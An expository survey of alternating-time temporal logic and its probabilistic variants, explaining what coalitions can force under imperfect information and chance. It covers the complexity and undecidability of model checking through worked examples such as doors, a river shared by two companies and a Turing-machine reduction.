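# Strategy logics under imperfect information and chance: what can be decided about what agents can force

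## What it means for a coalition to force an outcome

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring about over time, whatever the other agents do. The other agents count as opponents, even if they are friendly or indifferent in real life. Computer scientists use ATL to specify and check systems whose parts make their own choices, such as communication protocols, railway controllers and teams of robots. An engineer describes the system as a finite model and writes the requirement as a formula. A model-checking algorithm then determines whether the formula holds in the model.

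In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman worked mainly with agents who see the whole state of a system that contains no chance. Real agents usually see only part of the state, and chance usually affects what happens next. The probabilistic versions of the logic, PATL and PATL*, describe what a coalition can force in terms of probability. For example, a coalition may be able to guarantee that it reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9, but not with any higher probability. Hidden information and chance both change what a coalition can force and how hard it is to determine what it can force.

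### Goals over time

Temporal logic describes plays, the infinite sequences of states that a system might pass through. Xp ("next p") holds of a play if p is true one step from now. The formula p U q ("p until q") holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that. Two common abbreviations are Fp ("eventually p"), which means that p is true now or at some later step, and Gp ("always p"), which means that p is true at every step. Release, the dual of until, is written p R q and holds if q stays true up to and including the step at which p first becomes true, or forever if p never does.

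Before ATL, one could use these operators to ask whether every play of a system satisfies a goal, or whether some play does. For systems with several decision-makers, Alur and colleagues added the question of whether the agents in C can make choices that guarantee the goal no matter how the others choose. They wrote this as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, where ψ is the temporal goal. The older questions are special cases. If C contains every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ holds when some play satisfies ψ, and if C is empty, it holds when every play does.

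One example is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. The train must request permission to enter, and the controller may grant it, refuse it or delay. While the train has no permission, the controller can keep it out forever, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out holds. But the controller cannot make the train enter, because the train can stay away, and the train cannot enter without permission. Together they can get the train in, so ⟨⟨controller, train⟩⟩F in holds.

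In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. The richer logic ATL* allows any combination of operators. For example, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG¬request ∨ GF grant), from the same paper, has no equivalent in ATL. It means that agent a can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever.

The notation ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that there exists a strategy for each member of C such that, for all choices by the opponents, the resulting play satisfies ψ. The order of the two quantifiers matters because the coalition must commit to its strategies before the opponents respond. Suppose a host puts a prize behind the left or the right door at the same moment as a contestant opens one of them. The contestant cannot force a win, because whichever door the contestant commits to, the host can put the prize behind the other. Yet the host cannot force a loss either, because the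 contestant might open whichever door the host commits to. Alur and colleagues use a game with this pattern to show that a coalition's inability to force a goal does not give its opponents the power to prevent it. If the agents take turns instead of moving at once, one side always has a winning strategy.

### Acting on what one can see

Without the host, the prize is already behind either the left door or the right one, and an agent opens one door without knowing where the prize is. This case is enough to distinguish most of the notions that follow.

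The model comes from Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*. A stochastic concurrent game structure is a tuple (St, L, δ, ℓ, {∼ₐ}), in which

- St is a finite set of states;
- L gives the actions available to each agent in each state;
- δ takes a state and one action from every agent, all chosen simultaneously, and returns a probability distribution over next states;
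- ℓ lists the basic propositions that are true in each state;
- ∼ₐ is an equivalence relation for each agent a, where q ∼ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell q from q′.

An agent must have the same actions available in states that look alike to it, because otherwise it could use the available actions to tell them apart. The structure is deterministic if every distribution assigns probability 1 to a single next state. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, use observation functions instead of the relations. This is equivalent, since two states look alike to an agent when they produce the same observation. With only one agent, the structure is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the agent sees the state, and a partially observable one (POMDP) if it does not.

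The states in the two-door case are *left*, *right*, *won* and *lost*. In *left* and *right*, the agent a can open the left door or the right door. The correct choice leads to *won* and the wrong one to *lost*, and the play then stays in that state forever. Nothing in this structure is random, and the only difficulty is that a cannot distinguish *left* from *right* (*left* ∼ₐ *right*).

A strategy is a plan for every situation. An agent who sees the state always wins with the plan "open left in *left*, open right in *right*". An agent who cannot tell the two states apart cannot follow that plan. Strategies are therefore required to be uniform, which means that if agent a cannot distinguish q from q′ (written q ∼ₐ q′), a's strategy must make the same choice in both. The blindfolded agent has only two uniform strategies that do not involve chance, always opening left and always opening right.

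Agents who share a goal may also be unable to force it if their strategies must be uniform. *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (Jamroga and Dix, 2006) describes two robots who each receive one card from a deck of three (ace, king, queen) and see only their own. Robot a may keep its card or swap it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b may leave the ranking alone or change it so that the queen beats the ace. Suppose both want a to end up with the better card. For each of the six possible deals, some pair of actions achieves this. But when a holds the queen, it must swap if b has the king and keep its card if b has the ace. Robot a cannot tell these two deals apart, so no uniform pair of strategies wins every deal.

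*Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) sets out Pierre-Yves Schobbens's classification, which separates how much an agent sees (perfect or imperfect information) from how much it remembers (perfect or imperfect recall). An agent with perfect recall can base each choice on all its observations so far, while a memoryless agent can use only the current one. In each case, a strategy may be deterministic, with one fixed action per situation, or randomised, with a probability distribution over actions.

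The door example shows how memory and randomisation can substitute for each other. Suppose that after a wrong guess the empty door closes again and the agent faces the same view as before. A deterministic memoryless agent opens the same door every time and may never win. A deterministic agent with perfect recall can open the left door first and the right door second, so it wins by the second attempt wherever the prize is. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin before each attempt wins within n attempts with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 1, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees a win.

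### Adding probabilities

PATL* attaches a comparison with a number to the strategic operator. In the syntax of Belardinelli and colleagues, state formulas Φ and path formulas ψ are built as follows, where p is a basic proposition, d is a rational number between 0 and 1, and ⋈ is one of ≤, <, > and ≥:

Φ ::= p | ¬Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋈d ψ

ψ ::= Φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | Xψ | ψ U ψ | ψ R ψ

PATL is the fragment with ψ ::= XΦ | Φ U Φ | Φ R Φ, so each strategic operator again applies to a single temporal operator.

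To evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ at a state, fix a strategy for every agent, inside and outside the coalition. From then on everything is chance. If the history so far is h, ending in state q, then the probability of moving to q′ is

Σ_c σ(h)(c) · δ(q, c)(q′),

where the sum runs over joint actions c, and σ(h)(c) is the probability that the agents' strategies produce c after h. These step-by-step probabilities determine the probability of the set of plays that satisfy ψ. The formula is true if the coalition has a collection of uniform strategies, one per member, such that this probability is at least d against every strategy of the opponents. Here the coalition's strategies are memoryless; other versions of the logic let its members remember more. Each member has its own strategy and so, on the face of it, its own dice, although much of the PATL literature tacitly lets members share them.

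The opponents have no such restrictions. They may remember everything, see everything and randomise. This matters less than it may seem, because once the coalition has committed to a memoryless strategy, the opponents together face an MDP, and for until and release goals some deterministic memoryless response is as damaging as any other. The coalition's greater disadvantage is that it must commit first. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the max-min value, which the team can guarantee when it commits first, from the min-max value, which it can get when it responds to an opponent who commits first. PATL measures the max-min value, the more pessimistic of the two. In the game against the host, a contestant restricted to deterministic strategies has a max-min value of 0 and, if the host must also pick a door deterministically, a min-max value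 of 1. If both may randomise, both values are 1/2.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤d ψ means that C has a strategy that keeps the probability of ψ at or below d. It does not limit how high a probability of ψ C could guarantee. That limit is written ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩>d ψ, which means that whatever C does, some response keeps the probability of ψ at or below d.

Forcing an outcome with probability 1 is not quite the same as forcing it on every play, which is what ATL requires. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) points out that an ATL* formula can be read in a stochastic model by ignoring the numbers and treating every transition of positive probability as possible. If a door sticks on each pull with probability 1/2, an agent who keeps pulling eventually opens it with probability 1, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1 F open is true. The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is false under this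 reading, because the door sticks forever on one possible play.

### Having a strategy and knowing that it works

In the original two-door example, the agent has a single attempt and opens the left door with probability x. It wins with probability x if the prize is on the left and 1 − x if the prize is on the right. Can it force a win?

Objective ability requires a strategy that works from the actual state. If the prize is on the left, "open left" is such a strategy, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1 F won is true. If the prize is on the right, "open right" makes the same formula true. The agent therefore has the objective ability to win in both states, even though it doesn't know which side to open.

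Subjective ability requires one strategy that works from every state the coalition's members consider possible. The probability of winning that the agent can guarantee is then the smaller of x and 1 − x. Both deterministic strategies give 0. A fair coin (x = 1/2) gives 1/2, and every other x gives less. Under subjective ability, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1/2 F won is therefore true if the agent may randomise, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥d F won is false for every d above 1/2.

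The probability 1/2 comes from the agent's coin, not from any belief about where the prize is. The relation ∼ₐ records only that both states are possible and gives them no weights, so the agent must prepare for the worse one. If chance places the prize, the modeller can represent this in δ by adding an initial state from which the play moves to *left* or *right* with probability 1/2 each. From that initial state, "open left" wins with probability 1/2, and tossing a coin does not improve on this. With odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the left door, "open left" would win with probability 0.9. Whether the model should include this chance move depends on whether anyone knows the odds.

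A coalition of several agents has more states to cover than a single agent. Belardinelli and colleagues take the union, so the strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible. In the card game, suppose robot a holds the ace and robot b the queen. Neither can rule out that the other has the king, so the pair must cover three deals (ace–queen, ace–king and king–queen). The strategy "keep the card, leave the ranking alone" wins in all three. An alternative definition takes the intersection, as if the members could pool what they know, which would leave only the true deal to cover.

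Both the objective and the subjective notions of ability are in use. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023), an earlier paper on the deterministic case by Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, uses only the objective one. The objective notion fits a designer who knows the initial state and installs the strategies in advance, or a team that takes instructions from a better-informed boss. The subjective notion seems the natural one for an agent that has to find its own strategy with what it can see.

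### What an algorithm can decide

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. Model checking for coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable in general, even without chance, which is why so much of the literature restricts memory. For decidable problems, the next thing to know is how the cost grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a yes answer has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time. Δ₂ᴾ allows a polynomial-time algorithm to put questions to an oracle that answers NP problems at once. PSPACE bounds the memory by a polynomial and leaves the time free, EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows a double exponential, 2 to the power of an exponential. Each class contains the ones before it:

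P ⊆ NP ⊆ Δ₂ᴾ ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ 2EXPTIME.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it.

With full observation and no chance, ATL model checking is P-complete. To find where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p holds, the algorithm of Alur and colleagues starts with the states where p is true. It then repeatedly adds every state from which C can choose actions that guarantee that the next state is in the set, whatever the others choose. It stops when there are no new states to add, which must happen because the number of states is finite. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. In the doors example, the set starts as {*won*}, gains *left*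 and *right* in one round, and then stops growing. ATL* allows richer goals, but its model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete.

This backward iteration fails when states look alike. It added *left* because of one action and *right* because of another, but the blindfolded agent must choose the same action in both. A choice made in one state also binds the agent in every state that looks the same, however far away in the game. Jamroga and Dix show how hard this can make the problem by using satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) true. They turn the formula into a game in which a refuter picks one of the bracketed clauses. A verifier then picks a variable from that clause, declares it true or false, and wins if the declaration makes the clause true. All states in which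 the verifier must declare the same variable look alike to it. A uniform strategy therefore gives each variable a single value, and the verifier can force a win exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the verifier could remember which clause it was answering, it could call x₁ true in the first and false in the second, and win whether or not the formula was satisfiable. Model checking for memoryless agents with imperfect information is therefore NP-hard, as Schobbens had already proved by a somewhat different construction.

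There are infinitely many randomised strategies, so an algorithm cannot try them one by one. It can instead treat the probabilities as unknowns and solve for them. The existential theory of the reals (∃R) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and the complexity class of the same name lies between NP and PSPACE. In the two-door example, the agent can subjectively win with probability at least d if some real number x satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, x ≥ d and 1 − x ≥ d, which is possible exactly when d ≤ 1/2. These inequalities are linear, but when several agents randomise separately, their probabilities multiply, and the resulting polynomials are harder to solve.

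## Two companies on a river: chance with full observation

Two companies share a river. At every step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated, and both choose at the same moment. In this model from Berthon and colleagues, the water quality is low, normal or high. Suppose both companies can see which it is. Chance then enters only when they choose differently:

| Quality now | Both treat | One treats, one discharges | Both discharge |
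|---|---|---|---|
| High | high | high 3/4, normal 1/4 | normal |
| Normal | high | high 1/2, low 1/2 | low |
| Low | normal | normal 1/4, low 3/4 | low |

Berthon and colleagues are mainly interested in probabilities that people know only roughly, but here the numbers are exact.

### What one company can force

Together the companies can keep the water clean, because its quality never becomes low if it starts normal or high and both always treat. The case is harder when company 1 acts alone, with company 2 as its opponent.

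Suppose company 1 always treats. If the quality is normal, it becomes high at the next step with probability at least 1/2, whatever company 2 does. If it is low, it becomes normal with probability at least 1/4, and from there high with probability at least 1/2. So from either state, the river reaches high quality within two steps with probability at least 1/8. The probability that it has not reached high quality after 2n steps is at most (7/8)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Company 1 can therefore force high quality eventually with probability 1, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥1 F high is true in every state. If company 2 always discharges, the average wait for high quality is 10 steps from low and 6 from normal.

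Company 1 cannot prevent the river's quality from becoming low, though. Suppose company 2 always discharges. Whatever company 1 does, high quality becomes normal with probability at least 1/4, and normal becomes low with probability at least 1/2. The river again has a chance of at least 1/8 of becoming low within any two steps, so the probability that it never becomes low is 0. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩>0 G ¬low is therefore false in every state, even if company 1 remembers the whole history and randomises.

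The second calculation mirrors the first, because swapping high with low and treating with discharging leaves the model unchanged. Company 2 can therefore force the river to reach low quality eventually, just as company 1 can force it to reach high quality. Both can succeed because the river can reach the two levels at different times. If one company always treats and the other always discharges, then in the long run the quality is high two-fifths of the time, low two-fifths and normal one-fifth.

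Some goals have values strictly between 0 and 1. From normal quality, company 1 can reach high quality before the river is ever low with probability 1/2, and no strategy guarantees more.

### Value iteration

An algorithm can find such probabilities by working backwards from the goal, as the ATL algorithm does, but with a number for each state instead of a set of states. It starts with v₀ = 1 in the goal states and v₀ = 0 elsewhere. The goal states keep the value 1, and every other state q gets a new value in each round:

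vₙ₊₁(q) = max_x min_b Σ_a Σ_q′ x(a) · δ(q, (a, b))(q′) · vₙ(q′).

Here x ranges over the coalition's probability distributions over its actions a, and b over the opponents' actions. The number vₙ(q) is the highest probability with which the coalition can guarantee reaching the goal within n steps. Brice and colleagues prove that these numbers converge to the max-min value. For company 1 and high quality, they are:

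| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From normal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 39/64 | about 0.998 |
| From low | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 7/32 | 39/128 | about 0.997 |

After the first few rounds, each further round closes about 11% of the remaining gap to 1. The numbers never reach 1, but each is a probability that company 1 can guarantee, so it is safe to stop early.

Brice and colleagues explain that skipping the rounds and solving the equations for the final values directly can give wrong answers. If a state outside the goal leads only back to itself, its equation is v = v, and v = 1 is a solution although the true probability is 0. The true values are the smallest solution, which the iteration finds because it starts from below. Another remedy is discounting, where reaching the goal after k steps has value λᵏ for some λ slightly below 1. The equation for the loop becomes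 v = λv, and its only solution is 0.

Discounting makes the solution unique but does not make the iteration fast. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, note that the standard bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ). If λ is very close to 1, the bound can be exponential in the length of the input.

### When agents take turns

Suppose company 2 chooses after seeing what company 1 has done. The game is then turn-based, meaning that at most one agent has a choice in each state. The probabilities above stay the same, because for these goals company 1 does best by treating and company 2 does the most damage by discharging, whatever the other company does.

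In turn-based games with full observation, both sides have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. When only one agent is choosing, it gains nothing by randomising, because the result is a weighted average of what its actions would give, which cannot exceed the best of them. Memory does not help either, because the current state determines everything that can still happen.

An agent could still pick an action of the highest value every time and never make progress. Discounting rules this out because delay lowers the value. For each λ, taking the best action in every state gives an optimal strategy. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies, so some pair of them stays optimal as λ approaches 1, and that pair is also optimal without discounting.

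These strategies also serve as certificates. If the coalition can reach its goal with probability at least d, a strategy that does so proves it. Once this strategy is fixed, the opponents face an MDP, and linear programming finds their most damaging response in polynomial time. If the coalition cannot reach its goal with that probability, a strategy for the opponents proves it in the same way. The threshold problem is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, where coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

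For decades nobody could show that the problem is in P. As late as July 2026, the fastest known randomised method was the one in Zwick's (2026) *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*. Its running time is subexponential, which means that it grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

That changed within a few months. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on the night of 6 October, as Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More*. Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), groups several of them under "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games". In a mean-payoff game, every move carries a reward, and one player tries to raise the long-run average reward while the other tries to lower it. One manuscript covers these games without chance, and *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as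 hard as solving them* (2026) cites it with the date 25 September. The collection also has algorithms for stochastic mean-payoff games and for mean-payoff parity games.

The manuscript that matters for PATL is *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026). According to the manuscript, its algorithm works on all finite turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games with integer rewards and rational probabilities, and finds every state from which the value is at least 0. It takes 2^O((log(L+2))²) steps on an input of L bits. This bound is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

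Reachability is a special case. To check whether a coalition can reach its goal with probability at least a/b, we can make the goal states absorbing and give each move there the reward b − a and every other move the reward −a. If the coalition reaches the goal with probability P, the expected average reward is bP − a, which is at least 0 exactly when P ≥ a/b.

Soleymani and Farina found a different quasipolynomial algorithm at about the same time. They keep a cube that is certain to contain the list of all the states' values, and repeatedly cut an eighth off each side. Their method needs less information about the structure of the game. It solves turn-based reachability games exactly, and known polynomial-time translations extend it to turn-based stochastic games with discounted, mean-payoff and parity goals.

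In November, Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm that solves games of size N with k random positions in N^O(2ᵏ) operations, which is polynomial when k is fixed. The turn-based river has three such positions, one for each quality level at which the companies disagree. A polynomial-time algorithm without this restriction existed by 28 November. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among recent advances related to linear programming. PATL model checking on turn-based structures with full observation is therefore in P, as ATL model checking is. An algorithm can evaluate a nested formula from the inside out, solving one game for each strategic operator.

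### When agents move at once

Simultaneous moves are harder because an agent may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. The best probabilities and the resulting values can then be irrational numbers.

Recall the host who puts a prize behind the left or right door while a contestant opens one. Suppose the right door is faulty. If the prize is behind it and the contestant pulls it, it opens with probability 1/2; otherwise it sticks and they play the round again. Opening the wrong door loses the game. Let v be the contestant's value and x the probability of opening the left door. The contestant wins with probability x if the prize is on the left, and with probability (1 − x)(1 + v)/2 if it is on the right. The best x makes these equal, so

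v = x = (1 − v)(1 + v)/2, and hence v² + 2v − 1 = 0.

The solution is v = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Value iteration produces the fractions 1/3, 2/5, 7/17, 12/29 and so on, which approach v but never reach it.

Other odds of sticking give other square roots. If a chance move at the start sends the players into one of several such games, the value of the whole game is a weighted average of their values. Deciding whether it exceeds a threshold then means comparing a sum of square roots with a fraction, and the two numbers can be so close that separating them takes a great many digits. For decades computer scientists could not even show that this comparison is in NP. The threshold problem for two players who move simultaneously is at least as hard, and Brice and colleagues give ∃R as its best known upper bound.

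Taolue Chen and Jian Lu introduced PATL in 2007 for agents who see the whole state and move simultaneously, and claimed that its model checking is in NP ∩ coNP. In a footnote, Brice and colleagues object to the proof because it translates goals of linear temporal logic, which may combine temporal operators freely, into parity goals, and this translation does not run in polynomial time. (In a parity game, every state has a number, and the coalition wins if the largest number that recurs forever is even.)

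The objection is perhaps not decisive for PATL itself, since a single until or release needs only a very small automaton. The square roots seem to be a more serious problem. If the claimed bound held for exact thresholds, comparing sums of square roots would also be in NP ∩ coNP, which Chen and Lu's argument does not establish. PSPACE is a safer bound, which Brice and colleagues prove for formulas with next, until and always when the coalition's members share their randomness.

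Recent algorithms do not remove this difficulty. Soleymani and Farina approximate the values of discounted games with simultaneous moves in quasipolynomial time, but an approximation is not enough to determine whether a value meets a threshold when the two are equal or extremely close.

Model checking becomes easier if each probability applies to a single step. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, define such a logic, PAMC. Its model checking is in UP ∩ co-UP, a subclass of NP ∩ coNP in which certificates are unique. PAMC can express that company 1 can, at every step, stay out of low quality with probability at least 1/2 and remain in a position to do so again. This is true when the quality is normal or high. Yet company 1's probability of staying out of low quality forever is 0, because the risks accumulate. A guarantee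 for the whole life of a system requires PATL. Zhang and colleagues show that each logic can express properties that the other cannot.

### Richer goals and strategies as variables

PATL* allows goals such as GF high, which means that quality is high infinitely often. Company 1 can force this with probability 1 by always treating. But an agent may need memory for other PATL* goals, even if it sees everything. For example, if it has to visit two places, it may need to remember which one it has already visited.

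On turn-based structures, PATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. It is at least as hard as for ATL* because, in a turn-based game without chance, a coalition can force a goal with probability 1 exactly when it can force it on every play. The upper bound comes from translating the goal into a parity automaton that reads the play and supplies the necessary memory. The automaton, and the game that combines it with the model, may have doubly exponentially many states. A polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic parity games solves a game of that size in doubly exponential time. With simultaneous moves the problem remains decidable, because Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar showed how to define the values of such games in the arithmetic of real numbers. This argument does not give the same time bound.

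Probabilistic Strategy Logic goes further than PATL*, which has a fixed pattern in which the coalition commits and the opponents respond. It uses variables for strategies, so its formulas can state that two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company could make its own goal more likely by changing its strategy alone. Brice and colleagues note that this makes model checking undecidable in general. Restricting agents to memoryless strategies makes it decidable but still very demanding computationally. For the easiest known fragment that can express what a team can force when its members randomise separately, model checking is only known to be in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

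## Partners who remember everything but see different things

This section again considers systems without chance, in which every agent remembers everything it has observed. An algorithm can determine what a coalition can force if its members see the whole state, but no algorithm can do this for every system if each member sees a different part of the state.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman reported this in 2002, relying on a private communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, but for years nobody published a proof. Dima and Ţiplea gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They translate any Turing machine into a game that two partners can win exactly when the machine never halts.

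A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is at one cell and in one of finitely many states. The machine's rules specify, based on the head's state and the symbol under it, which symbol the head writes, which state it enters and whether it moves one cell left or right. The machine halts if no rule covers the current state and symbol, or if the head would move off the left end of the tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it halts.

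### What each partner sees

The game has three agents, with agents 1 and 2 as the partners and agent 3 as their opponent. The proposition *ok* is true in every state except an error state, and the partners want to keep it true forever, so the formula is ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok.

Agent 3 sees everything but makes only one kind of choice. The game begins with an opening phase, and at each step agent 3 either prolongs this phase or ends it. While the phase lasts, the proposition p₁ is true at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and p₂ is true at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Agent 1 sees only whether p₁ is true, and agent 2 sees only whether p₂ is true. Once the phase ends, neither proposition is ever true again. Each partner is left with a count of how often it saw its own proposition, and the two counts together identify one place on the machine's tape:

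| Place on the tape | Left border | Cell 1 | Separator 1 | Cell 2 | Separator 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's count | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2's count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neither partner can identify the place from its own count. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right. Agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right, or the left border from cell 1. Their strategies must be uniform, so each partner must act the same way at two neighbouring places it cannot tell apart.

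### How the partners lay out a computation

Each play describes only one cell of the tape. In the play for cell 1, the current state of the game records the symbol in cell 1 and whether the head is there. The play for cell 2 does the same for cell 2, and so on. Together, all plays of the same length describe the whole tape.

The partners' limited views tie these plays together, as the start of the computation shows. At the left border, agent 2 must at one point choose the action "start", because any other action leads to the error state. It cannot tell the border from cell 1, so it chooses "start" in cell 1 too, which places the head there in the machine's initial state.

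Now suppose the head is at cell 2 in state q and reads the symbol b, and that the machine's rule is to write b′, enter state q′ and move right. The game takes two steps to reproduce this:

| | Cell 1 | Separator 1 | Cell 2 | Separator 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a | empty | b, head in q | empty | c |
| After one step | a | empty | b′ | "q to q′, right" | c |
| After two steps | a | empty | b′ | empty | c, head in q′ |

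In the play for cell 2, the partners avoid the error state only if agent 1 chooses the action "q to q′, right". The cell then holds b′ and no longer has the head. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this play from the one for separator 2, so it chooses the same action there, and the separator stores the move. At the next step, agent 2 must repeat the action at separator 2 to avoid the error state, and this empties the separator. Agent 2 cannot distinguish separator 2 from cell 3, so it repeats the action there too, and the head appears in cell 3.

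Everywhere else, the partners must do nothing. For example, agent 1 cannot invent a move at separator 1, because it would have to choose the same action in cell 1, where that action leads to an error. When the machine moves left, the partners swap roles. The tape never runs out, because a longer opening phase adds one blank cell for every two steps.

If the machine runs forever, each partner can simulate it privately. The partner uses its count and the number of steps so far to work out whether the head is nearby, then chooses the action that the machine's rules require, so no play ever reaches the error state.

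Suppose instead that the machine halts. Only one action was safe at each earlier step, so strategies that have avoided an error must have reproduced the computation exactly. If the machine halts because no rule applies, every action in the play for the head's current cell leads to the error state. If it halts because the head would leave the tape, agent 2 would have to choose the leftward move in cell 1 and therefore also at the border, where it causes an error. In either case, agent 3 defeats the partners by ending the opening phase at the right moment. Agent 3 can examine only one place per play, but the partners do not know which, so they must act correctly at every place.

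A model-checking algorithm could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which is impossible. The formula is the same for every machine, so the difficulty comes entirely from the models.

Three agents are enough, and a deterministic game needs all three, because if every agent belonged to the coalition, the members could agree on one play in advance. In a stochastic model, a coin can replace agent 3 and end the opening phase at a random moment. Any error would occur after finitely many steps and so have positive probability. The partners could then keep *ok* true with probability 1 exactly when the machine never halts.

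Dima and Ţiplea point out that the partners' winning strategies are primitive recursive, which means that a program can compute them using loops whose length is set before they start. But no program can determine beforehand whether such strategies will succeed. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), model checking is just as hard, in the cases the paper covers, when strategies must use finite memory but the memory can be of any size.

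### Why one agent can keep track and two cannot

A single agent with perfect recall does not cause this trouble in a deterministic world. It can keep a list of the states it might be in. If the list is S and the agent chooses action c and then observes o, the new list is

S′ = {q′ : some q in S can lead to q′ under c, and q′ looks like o}.

Recall the two doors, in the version where a wrong guess lets the agent try again. The list starts as {*left*, *right*}. If the agent opens the left door and finds nothing, the list shrinks to {*right*}, and the agent knows what to do. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such lists. An algorithm can treat each list as a state of a larger game, in which the agent sees everything, and solve that game. (With chance, the agent must also track how probable each state is, and the problem becomes undecidable even for one agent.)

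An agent may reach its goal without noticing, so Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, keep a second list of the states in which the goal might still be unmet. The agent has certainly succeeded when this list is empty.

Two partners need more than lists of states. In the tape game, neither partner ever considers more than two places possible. But what agent 1 should do depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 might have seen, and so on. Suppose the play is at cell 2. Both partners know that it is not at the left border, but agent 2 thinks it might be at separator 1. If it were, agent 1 would think it might be at cell 1, and if it were at cell 1, agent 2 would be unable to rule out the border. *Information Tracking* (Berwanger 2010) uses a similar puzzle,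 in which two players each see a positive number and know only that the numbers are equal or that the second is one larger.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. However far to the right the play is, it never becomes common knowledge that the play is not at the border. Being farther right only increases the number of reasoning steps needed to get back to the border. For several players, the counterpart of a list must record what each player considers possible about the others, so the construction by Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala produces an infinite game tree.

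Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, find the same growing chains in the earlier undecidability proofs. They therefore study games in which the players repeatedly regain common knowledge of the state in every play. In such games the chains have a maximum length, and it is decidable whether the players can win together. This problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose yes answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. Testing whether a game has this property is easy, but it is undecidable whether the players ever attain common knowledge within a given part of a game.

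Common knowledge can be hard to attain even in small settings. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a human and an AI system with an alarm that the human can reset by pressing a button. The two never attain common knowledge that the alarm is off, however many times in a row the human presses the button.

### Partners in a hierarchy

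One way to cut the chains is hierarchical observation, which ranks the agents so that each sees at least as much as everyone below it. If a ranks above b, then q ∼ₐ q′ implies q ∼_b q′. The tape game violates this condition because each partner sees something the other does not.

If agent 1 sees p₂ as well as p₁, it knows both counts and can tell a cell from the separator to its right. When the head first moves right, agent 1 can choose the required action in cell 1 and do nothing at separator 1. The separator then never stores the move, the head vanishes, and the partners are safe forever. They therefore win whenever the machine's first move is to the right, even if the machine would halt later. Agent 2 still confuses each separator with the next cell, but these pairs no longer form a chain.

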